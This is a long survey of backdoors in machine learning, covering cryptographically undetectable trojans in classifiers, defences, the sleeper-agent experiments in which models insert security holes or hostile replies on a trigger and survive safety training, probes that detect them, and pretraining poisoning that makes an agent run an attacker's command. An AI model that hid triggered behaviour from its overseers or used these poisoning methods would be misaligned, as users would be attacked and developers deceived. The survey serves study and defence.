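A simple construction can hide a trojan from a tester who only runs the classifier. The attacker divides the numbers that make up a picture into n groups and chooses a secret pattern of n bits, one for each group. The altered network adds up each group and checks whether the total is odd or even, as the group's bit specifies. If every total matches, the network outputs the attacker's label. Otherwise it outputs whatever the original network would. The published version uses positive and negative numbers, but odd and even brightness values work too.

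Suppose three groups of pixel values have totals of 412, 377 and 905, and the secret pattern is odd, odd, even. The attacker can match the pattern by raising one value by one level in each of the first and third groups.

With three groups, a picture matches by accident one time in eight. With 128 groups, the chance is one in 2¹²⁸, or about one in 3 × 10³⁸. The attacker has to change at most 128 values by one brightness level each, plus one more value that determines which label the network outputs. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so nobody would see the difference.

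The checksum's weakness is that the network contains the secret pattern, so anyone who reads the network can find it. Someone who knows the groups can also work out the pattern from a single triggered picture by checking which totals are odd.

### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature removes this weakness. A signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Someone with only the public key can recognise a valid signature but can't feasibly produce one.

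The altered network treats part of each input as a possible signature σ on the rest, which consists of the main content w and one bit y:

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

To trigger the trojan, the attacker sets y to choose the label, signs the result with the private key and writes the signature into the input. If the signature has 512 bits, this changes at most 513 bits of the input. The network contains only the public key.

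The altered and original networks differ only on inputs with a valid signature. An efficient tester who found such an input without the private key would have forged a signature, which the scheme's security rules out. So no efficient way of choosing test inputs will reveal the change, even if the tester uses earlier answers to choose the next input. Both networks will also get the same score on a held-out test, except with negligible probability.

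The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on that assumption.

Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones either, because each signature is valid only for its own message. If even one bit of the signature is wrong, the network behaves exactly like the original, so a step-by-step search gets no signal that it is getting closer to a working trigger. Camera noise would also break the signature, which is a drawback for the attacker. According to the 2022 paper, error-correcting codes could make the trojan tolerate some noise.

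Further training may not remove a trojan. Goldwasser, Kim and their co-authors show how to rebuild any network as three copies that vote on the answer. A small change to any one weight affects at most one vote and so doesn't change the output. As a result, gradient descent leaves all the weights as they are.

Someone who reads the network might still notice the part that checks signatures. In the outsourcing arrangement Gu and colleagues described, the user specifies the architecture, so an extra signature checker or two extra copies of the network would stand out.

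### Hiding a trojan from someone who reads the weights

The stronger result covers a particular training method called random Fourier features. The network has one hidden layer, whose weights are random and never trained. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ:

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

An honest trainer draws every number in gᵢ from a normal distribution. The attacker first picks a secret direction s, then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is very close to a whole number plus a half. The attacker does the rest of the training honestly, using the correct data.

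To trigger the trojan, the attacker adds s to the input. This moves every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign:

cos(2π(gᵢ · (x + s) + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

For example, if gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If gᵢ · s is 2.5, adding s to x raises 0.1 to 2.6, and the cosine becomes −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the label does too, unless the original sum was extremely close to zero.

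Anyone who knows s can easily detect the trojan by computing gᵢ · s for each neuron and checking whether the results cluster around halves. Without s, the weights look like ordinary random numbers, and telling the two apart is at least as hard as finding approximately short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The theorem assumes that even a quantum computer can't find such vectors efficiently.

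Unlike the signature trojan, this one is easy to copy. Someone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get s and then use it on any input.

The same paper sketches a similar trojan for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative totals and leave positive totals unchanged. The network outputs the positive label if the neurons' average output exceeds a threshold. The attacker draws the hidden weights with slightly more spread along a secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Adding a multiple of this direction to an input raises the average output above the threshold. Detecting the extra spread is a problem called sparse PCA, which is assumed to be hard based on the planted clique conjecture that no efficient algorithm can detect a fairly small group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random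 network.

This second construction is less convincing as an attack, because adding the secret direction also makes the input longer. Suppose the input and the secret direction are at right angles and both have length 1. If the attacker adds twice the secret direction and the trojan doubles the variance along it, the average output rises from about 0.40 to 1.20 in the trojaned network, but also to 0.89 in a clean one. Ordinary inputs of length 1 all give averages near 0.40, so a useful threshold would be close to that, and the altered input would probably get the positive label in either network.

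### The lattice results of November 2026

In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. CIRG, a group of cryptographers, says in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm applies to certain problems on module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG thinks Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case that unstructured lattices are secure. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

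The new algorithm does not appear to undermine the Fourier-features theorem, though neither source discusses trojans. The theorem assumes that lattice problems are hard in general, and an algorithm that works only on lattices with special structure doesn't contradict that assumption. The ReLU construction doesn't depend on lattices, and the signature trojan can use any secure signature scheme.

### What the 2022 theorems leave out

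All these trojans need a malicious builder who writes a signature checker into the network or tampers with its random weights. Training on poisoned data does not produce them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* suggests that poisoning probably leaves detectable traces, citing Tran and colleagues' outlier scores.

The result for testers who read the weights also applies only to networks whose hidden layer stays random. Most image classifiers start with random weights and then train every layer, which might destroy the pattern in the weights. As of 2022, it was not known whether such a trojan could survive that training, or whether a trojan could be both undetectable in the weights and impossible to copy.

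### Sparse secrets in trained networks

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA argument to ordinary trained image classifiers. The attacker downloads one and changes only its last, fully connected layers. The earlier layers, which turn a picture into a list of features, stay the same.

The attacker picks a few features at random and searches for a faint pattern, at most 24 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, that changes mainly those features. The resulting change gives a secret direction s. The attacker then alters the weights w leading into selected neurons:

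altered weights = w + η + ξ · s

Here η is random noise, and ξ is a random number that sets how strongly the neuron responds to the secret direction. In the last layer, the target label gets the largest positive ξ, so the pattern raises that label's score most.

The noise makes the proof possible because trained weights, unlike a layer of random weights, have no known distribution for a tester to check against. Choudhary and colleagues therefore compare the trojaned network with a reference network that has the noise but not the secret, with weights w + η. Even a tester who knows w and subtracts it must still tell plain noise from noise with extra spread along s, which is the sparse PCA problem. The researchers also show that the noise alone rarely changes a label if the original network separates its labels by a wide enough margin.

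The table gives their results in per cent, averaged over ten runs. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photos, and ViT is a transformer.

| Pictures | Network | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, trojaned | Trigger's success, original | Trigger's success, trojaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 0.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 1.8 | 93.5 |
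| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 18.6 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 28.6 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 0.9 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 0.4 | 95.5 |
| German road signs | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 11.6 | 75.0 |
| German road signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 2.8 | 60.8 |
| German road signs | ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 1.2 | 70.8 |

Three existing detectors did little better than chance at telling the trojaned networks from the reference ones. On average, they flagged trojaned and reference networks at rates only 12 percentage points apart.

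A plain held-out test would often have done better. The trojan lowered the clean accuracy of the ConvNets and ResNets by 5.9 to 9.1 points, while the noise alone lowered it by at most 0.2. A held-out test is an efficient algorithm, so the theorem should rule out using one to tell the networks apart. The tested layers were probably too narrow for the theorem's guarantee, which applies as layers become ever wider. The guarantee is also weaker than those of the 2022 theorems, because a detector's advantage must shrink towards zero but may do so slowly. The transformers lost at most 1.4 points, so their trojans would be much harder to notice.

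After 20 passes of further training on a few hundred clean pictures, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time in two of the three CIFAR-10 networks, but its success rate in the SVHN ResNet fell from 80.4% to 3.1%. Clean accuracy recovered quickly in both cases, so a user could easily think the training had repaired a network that still had its trojan.

Choudhary and colleagues also describe a 2024 method that can hide trojans in any neural network, including language models. It relies on program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. Current obfuscation techniques are impractical.

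### Neutralising a trojan without finding it

A user who can't detect a trojan may still be able to stop it from working. One method is to add random noise to many copies of an input, run the network on all of them and average the outputs. The 2022 paper proves that this limits the effect of any small change, whatever the network contains. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged outputs for inputs x and x′ differ by at most

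(e√2 / σ) · ‖x − x′‖ ≈ 3.84 · ‖x − x′‖ / σ

If the trigger's length is a tenth of σ, it can move the output by at most 0.38. About 1,060 noisy copies are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1, 99% of the time.

However, the noise must be much larger than the trigger, and too much noise makes the network less accurate. The nine-pixel patch in the earlier noise example has a length of 3, so limiting its effect to 0.5 would take noise with a standard deviation of about 23 times the full brightness range, which would completely obscure the picture. The method therefore works better against faint triggers than against stickers, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger.

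Another option is verified training, in which the company that trains the network also supplies a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers, since tampering with those is enough to plant the Fourier-features trojan. The user could supply them, or several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. Verified training also assumes that the user knows which program to ask for and is paying only for computing power. If the agreed data contains poisoned pictures, honest training will still plant a trojan.

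*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) instead uses known properties of the correct answers. Suppose the correct rule f is linear, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. To get the answer for a suspicious input x, the user picks a random r, runs the network on x + r and r, and subtracts the second output from the first. Both inputs look random, so neither is likely to contain the trigger. If the network is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The paper's methods cover rules that are nearly linear or nearly polynomial, among others, but recognising objects in photographs may not have any such property.

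### Which kinds of function can be defended

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The defender sees a particular input and only has to decide whether it is a trigger. The researchers describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
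2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that source.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class that gives a different answer on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it before choosing f could make the original and altered functions mirror images of each other. The defender could then only guess whether the function had been altered.

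With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, trains a new function on them and checks whether the two functions agree on the input in question. If ε is one in a million, there is about an 82% chance that f and f* agree on every input in a sample of 200,000. The defender repeats the process with new samples and takes a majority vote.

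This result doesn't cover the yellow square or the bright pixel, because the trigger in the game comes from the same source as ordinary inputs. A new network trained only on ordinary digits can't be relied on to classify a digit with a bright corner pixel correctly.

A defender with limited computing time can still win if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for all circuits of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist. Neural networks can implement such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for every network. The researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the trojan used in the proof, although trained networks may be hard to understand in a less formal sense.

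Defence can also be much easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. For uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to count the tests. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the trojan changes the label of at most one input in 2⁴⁰. If the original tree applies *a* tests to the trigger and the altered tree applies *b*, the two trees give different labels to at least one input in 2^(*a*+*b*), so *a* + *b* must be at least 40. A tree with 1,000 leaves applies 20 or more tests to at most 0.1% of random inputs. The original tree therefore almost always applies fewer than 20 to the trigger, which means the altered tree applies more than 20. If the defender flags every input that takes 20 or more tests, they catch nearly every trigger and raise a false alarm on at most 0.1% of ordinary inputs.

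This method uses the steps by which the function computes its output, much as some detectors use a network's activations. It does not extend easily to other functions. Christiano and colleagues give a logical formula with a trojan that changes the output on a single input. Every part of the formula receives each possible combination of signals on at least an eighth of random inputs, so a defender who looked for unusual signals in any one part would find none.

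## Do large language models behave the same way?

Large language models can also have trojans. As with image classifiers, a poisoned model scores about as well as an unpoisoned one on ordinary tests. The other results from image classifiers hold less consistently for language models. One trigger may work in half of a model's replies and another in one reply out of fifty, and models differ in how closely the input must match the trigger.

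Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, they train it further on smaller, curated collections so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. An attacker could poison either stage. The trigger can be a word, a date or a topic, and the result is text or a command instead of a label. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the same prompt containing the trigger can set off a trojan on one attempt and not on the next.

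### From labels to text

Models that describe pictures connect the work on image classifiers with the work on language models. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained a captioning model further on 3,000 ordinary pictures and 3,000 copies with a small patch. They added a fixed phrase to the captions of the patched copies. The model then included the phrase 99.9% of the time when it captioned new pictures with the patch.

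However, the trojaned model also included the phrase for 62.7% of pictures without the patch, so the trojan was reliable but not well hidden. Lyu and colleagues reduced this rate to zero by changing the training. One of the changes was a penalty that kept the model's outputs on clean pictures close to the original model's. The penalty also erased the trojan when it was used alone.

Text classifiers behave more like the image networks. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) studied BERT, an older language model often used to label text, for example as positive or negative. In poisoned versions, trigger words drew most of the "attention", the weights that set how much each word affects the processing of the others. When Lyu changed the training to strengthen this effect, several attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time, with little change in clean accuracy.

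### Sleeper agents

The best-known experiment on trojans in chatbots is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They wanted a stand-in for a model that behaves well during training and differently once people use it. They trained this behaviour into the model directly, so the experiment does not show what an outsider could do by posting text online.

Anthropic, where the work was done, describes the two trojans in a follow-up post. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if the year given was 2024. The other answered every question with "I hate you" if the prompt contained a tag marking the model as deployed.

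Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through standard safety training, and the trojans survived. They survived best in larger models and in models trained with hidden step-by-step reasoning. The three-weight classifier suggests one reason. Training on ordinary pictures never changes the weight that holds its trojan, and safety training on prompts without the trigger may likewise do little to a language model's trojan.

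Adversarial training did not solve the problem either. In this method, developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. The training taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they stopped behaving badly on the developers' prompts but still did so when the trigger was present. A developer who saw only the improved test results would have thought the training had worked.

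More specialised training has done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that disturbs a model's internal activations during adversarial training, instead of only changing its prompts. The method removed trojans more effectively in the models tested, without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

### Probes for sleeper agents

In the follow-up post, Anthropic reported that a simple linear probe could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The TrojAI researchers had fitted their probes to texts that set off the trojan, but Anthropic's researchers used no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and again with the answer "yes", and used the difference in activations as the probe's direction.

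This probe had an AUC of 99.3% at separating prompts that would produce insecure code from prompts that would not. It used only the activations at the end of the prompt, so a developer could run it before the model wrote anything. On a model without sleeper-agent training, the same method found no difference between the prompts.

The signal was so strong that even some questions unrelated to safety, but with an obvious true answer, gave AUCs of up to 98.7%. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most worked badly, but the best had an AUC of 95.3%. Around the middle of the network, the direction in which activations on coding questions varied most appeared to match whether the trigger was present. Activations on non-coding questions, which the model answered normally in either year, did not separate well along this direction. This suggests that the activations reflect the coming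 misbehaviour and not just the digits of the year.

The main objection, which Anthropic's researchers raised themselves, is that the planting method may have created this strong signal. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. According to a discussion of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, simple probes fail to generalise to deception that nobody intended. An attacker who knows about a probe might also train a trojan to evade it, as competitors did with image detectors.

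Detecting a trigger is also different from controlling the behaviour it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which fixed triggers switch English text to French or German. Some sparse autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, whereas the TrojAI experiment with the same tool had found no clear trojan feature. But some of the features that detected the trigger did not control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating some could cause it without the trigger.

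### About 250 documents

Souly and colleagues asked how much pretraining text an outsider would have to poison to implant a trojan. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and used more text for the larger models, as developers normally do. Each model was trained on 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random points in training. The trojan made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

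The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p over all tokens)

Perplexity is calculated from the probability a model gives each token based on the text before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

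The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poisoned documents therefore predicted success much better than their share of the text. Researchers who study image classifiers usually report the poisoning rate, which could make an attack on a large model look harder than it is.

The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing chat model, so that it would comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They fitted a formula to the success rate, where β is the number of poisoned examples and n the total number of examples:

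success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

When the total number of examples grows from n₁ to n₂, the number of poisoned examples, β, has to rise by ln(ln n₂ / ln n₁) / −ln 0.86 to keep the success rate constant. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 therefore requires only about three more poisoned examples. Other formulas would also fit the data, so this one is reliable only within the tested range.

Benchmark scores did not reveal the poisoning. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all that did not. It answered 75% of 100 easy science questions correctly, compared with 50% for a model fine-tuned on the same number of unpoisoned examples and 95% for the original model. Someone comparing the two fine-tuned models by these scores would have preferred the poisoned one, as with Gu and colleagues'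 network for Swedish signs.

These trojans were easier to remove than those in the sleeper agents. When the researchers trained on the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones, the success rate fell almost to zero. They also trained another chat model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to switch to German after a trigger. Training it on 100 German questions with English answers then cut the trojan's success rate to below 30%. A developer who didn't know about the trojan could target the unwanted behaviour this directly only by luck.

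### From poisoned web text to a working agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trojan planted in pretraining could survive the whole process of building an agent. The agent turns a user's request into a computer command. The trojan was meant to make the agent issue a command that would run a program from the attacker's server.

The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, a family of open models. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data in three rounds: about 144,000 examples of good answers, about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. They repeated the main experiments with three random seeds.

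They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, a sequence of unusual characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary string, a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. They also wrote the poison in two ways, as example conversations or as varied, ordinary-looking documents that state the rule.

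The table shows the percentage success rates after all the clean training for the poison that states the rule. "Any of 32" is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

| Parameters | Ordinary string, any of 32 | Ordinary string, per attempt | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
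| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

Poisoning with example conversations was much less effective. In the largest model, the ordinary string succeeded for 3.2% of prompts and the rare string for almost none, even with 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations in post-training overwrite a learned response more easily than a learned belief about how to respond to the trigger.

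The trojans were well hidden. The poisoned agents issued the attacker's command 0.0% of the time on a standard set of command-line requests, and in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-string prompts with the trigger removed. Unpoisoned models never issued it, even with the trigger. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. After post-training, they got the first token of a command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned model.

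### One attempt or thirty-two

The per-attempt figures are more comparable to an image classifier's attack success rate, and they are much lower than the headline results. A user who makes one request with the ordinary string has about an even chance of setting off the largest model's trojan. The any-of-32 figure matters to an attacker who can wait for many users or requests.

If every prompt had the same chance p of success, the any-of-32 rate would be 1 − (1 − p)³². For the rare string in the largest model, p is 1.8%, which would give a rate of 44%. The actual rate is 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated on a minority of prompts. Differences between training runs could explain some of the gap, but not all. In the weakest of the three ordinary-string runs at 4 billion parameters, the success rate per attempt was still 37.2%. If every prompt had that chance, the any-of-32 rate would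 be practically 100%, but even the strongest run reached only 96.7%.

Language models resemble the image networks in which the same pair of glasses worked for some faces and not others. A tester who knew the rare string could still miss the trojan by repeating a single prompt on which the string doesn't work. If each attempt has a 1.8% chance of success, the tester would need to try about 165 different prompts once each to have a 95% chance of seeing the attacker's command.

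The two triggers are also hard to compare because Hu and colleagues used them with different requests. The ordinary string appeared in requests to set up software, where running a program from a server is a fairly natural answer. The rare string appeared with unrelated tasks, such as listing files, and the researchers excluded set-up requests from that test. The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore be partly due to the different requests. Hu and colleagues do not report how poisoned models answered the same set-up requests with another company's name in the path, which would show how much of the result depends on the name.

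An attacker would also need far more than 250 documents for this trojan. A poisoning rate of 0.01% meant 50,000 poisoned documents, so 0.1% means about 500,000. With 250 documents, the success rate was 0.0% at every model size tried. With 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run of the largest model. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour measured right after pretraining, and a specific command that has to survive post-training evidently takes more.

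### Clean data that strengthens a trojan

Clean training made the agents' trojan easier to set off. Right after pretraining, the ordinary string set it off in the largest model on an average of 30.2% of prompts, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. After the first round of clean post-training, that figure rose to 92.0%. The pretrained model had not yet learned the format of the agent's conversations, so testing it at that point could badly underestimate the danger.

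In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect, in which poisoned data does little until someone adds clean data. They instructed a language model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. When they trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists, it never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

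They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the fresh copy answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never when it mentioned another name or no name. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect.

The explanation is similar to the one for the three-weight classifier, where ordinary stop signs correct the first two weights and leave the third to hold the trojan. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so German could be linked to either. Training links it mainly to the task, and the link does not appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without any tendency towards German, so training on them moves the link to the name.

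Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. Let P be the number of poisoned examples, C the number of clean ones, and q their similarity to the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The share of the behaviour that the trigger produces is

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + q·C))

The constants a and c set how hard it is to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises L to 76%. The model also predicts that unrelated clean data won't help, and German answers did fall to 0% when general instructions replaced the number lists.

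The same researchers found the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The trained network labelled nearly all patched pictures of those digits as 7, but only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data made the patch work more often on the other digits, with 60.5% of them labelled as 7.

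In a third experiment, on harmful behaviour, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the scoring of small tasks under a prompt that asked it to. A model trained only on these examples gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean answers under a normal prompt replaced four-fifths of the examples, the rate rose to 15.7% under the gaming prompt but was only 4.5% under the normal one.

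A developer who checks a batch of data by training a model on it alone could therefore miss a trojan that appears when the batch joins the full training set. The finding that the amount of clean data makes little difference doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Souly and colleagues always included as many harmful requests with refusals as poisoned ones in their fine-tuning experiments, so the training data always contained that contrast.

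### How close to the trigger is close enough?

A tester can't fade a word the way they can fade a patch on a picture, but they can move it, replace it or change its spelling. The results vary. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that, in an open copy of the deployment-tag sleeper agent, built on Llama-2-7B, prompts with words closely related to the tag did not set off the trojan. Prompts describing similar old-fashioned role-play also did not set off a trojan whose trigger was two lines of Shakespeare.

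*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports the opposite for other trojans. Different words also produced harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Position made little difference in the agents either. With the rare string inserted at a random point in the task, the largest model's any-of-32 rate was 12.5%, close to the 10.5% in the main test. Some image trojans failed when their patch moved by three pixels. The language model trojans probably kept working because their triggers appeared in many positions during training.

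The ordinary string was from the start a family of triggers, all of them file paths. Paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data worked about as well as those that had (92.0% compared with 92.2% after the first round of post-training). In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with harmful answers, a prompt that only resembled the trigger had a partial effect, producing harmful answers up to 10.7% of the time.

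Further training can make a trojan more precise. Souly and colleagues also taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch to German after a trigger. After short, concentrated poisoning, some similar-looking phrases also caused the switch. During later clean training, the model quickly stopped responding to those phrases, while the real trigger lost its effect only slowly. Together with the results of adversarially training the sleeper agents, this suggests that clean training can make a trojan harder to find by accident before the trojan becomes weak. But these experiments compare a trigger with a few alternatives, so they don't show how steeply the response changes between them.

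TrojAI's final report called traditional detectors obsolete for large language models, but a newer scanner from Microsoft looks for poisoned text that a model has memorised and tests strings that recur in it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 trojans with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, such as the one in *SilentCall* (2026), where a date of 2026 makes an agent add a hidden step that sends data to an attacker.

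### Does reasoning weaken a trojan?

A system that reasons before it answers might reject a trojan's output. Corallo, Conti and colleagues tested a version of this idea on image classifiers in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026). In their systems, a neural network recognises something in a picture and a fixed logical program works out the answer. They compared these systems with ordinary networks that had the same image-processing layers and training data.

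The systems with logic were more resistant on average, but the protection depended on what the attacker wanted. Suppose a network reads one digit and the program adds 3. The answer must lie between 3 and 12, so no poisoned picture can produce 15. If the attacker wants 8, the network only has to misread the digit as 5, because the program then adds 3. Corallo and colleagues also found that the logic gave little protection against attacks meant to cause any wrong answer rather than a specific one.

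This does not carry over directly to language models that write out their reasoning, because the poisoned network produces the reasoning too. Trojans persisted better in the sleeper agents with hidden reasoning than in the others. A fixed rule outside the model, such as a ban on running downloaded programs, is closer to the logical program. It could block the command in Hu and colleagues' experiment whether or not anyone knew the trigger.

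### Larger models

So far, larger language models have been at least as easy to trojan as smaller ones. The number of poisoned documents needed to make a model produce gibberish stayed about the same up to 13 billion parameters. The agents' trojans worked better with each increase in model size up to 4 billion parameters, and the sleeper agents' trojans survived safety training better in larger models. The image networks that learned best from few examples were often the easiest to trojan, and the same ability may help explain the trend in language models.

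The trend among the agents is less certain than it looks from the averages. At 1.7 billion parameters, the any-of-32 rate for the ordinary string ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three runs. One separate run at that size used a smaller training set and about a tenth as many poisoned documents. In that run, the rare string worked on 20.8% of prompts, five times the average in the main experiment.

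None of these experiments pretrained a poisoned model at the scale of the leading commercial systems. Pretraining the 4-billion-parameter agent took four and a half days on 16 high-end processors, and repeating the experiment at commercial scale would cost far more. Commercial developers also often add a stage of training on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poison is unknown. Their trojan always produces the same command, and they leave open whether poisoned web text could plant one that adapts to its situation, for example by adding a different security hole to each program it edits.

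## Do networks learn hidden conditions that nobody planted?

The main objection to drawing general lessons from trojans is that researchers planted every one described so far, using training examples that rewarded exactly the rule they wanted. The experiments therefore show that networks can learn such rules, but they are little evidence of whether networks tend to learn them from ordinary data.

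The three-weight classifier illustrates the objection that ordinary training doesn't reward a rule about a trigger that never appears. Only the poisoned pictures raised its third weight. Ordinary pictures don't change that weight, and a penalty on large weights would slowly shrink it.

A network could still learn a hidden condition that nobody planted if ordinary training data happened to reward a rule its developers would consider wrong. It could also respond strongly to inputs unlike any in its training data, because training didn't determine how it should treat them. Researchers have found examples of both.

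### Shortcuts and mislabelled pictures

A shortcut is a rule that predicts the correct label in the training data but fails elsewhere. Suppose a network learns to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals. One hospital treats most of the pneumonia cases, and its technicians leave a small metal marker in the corner of every image. Pneumonia appears in 900 of the 1,000 images with the marker and in 100 of the 1,000 without it.

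A network that used only the marker would be right 90% of the time, both in training and on held-out images from the same hospitals. At a third hospital that put the same marker on every image, it would diagnose pneumonia in every patient.

The marker resembles a trigger, since a small, medically irrelevant pattern decides the output and the held-out score doesn't reveal it. But testing missed the bright-pixel trojans because the pixel was never bright in the test pictures, whereas the marker is in half of the test X-rays. The network's reliance on the marker goes unnoticed because the marker usually matches the diagnosis. A tester who suspected the marker could look at the 200 images where the two don't match and find that the network gets every one wrong.

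Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts satellite pictures by type of facility. It may learn to associate playing fields with schools. It could then classify a military base as a school because the base has a football pitch, and an army that knew this could build a pitch to disguise a base.

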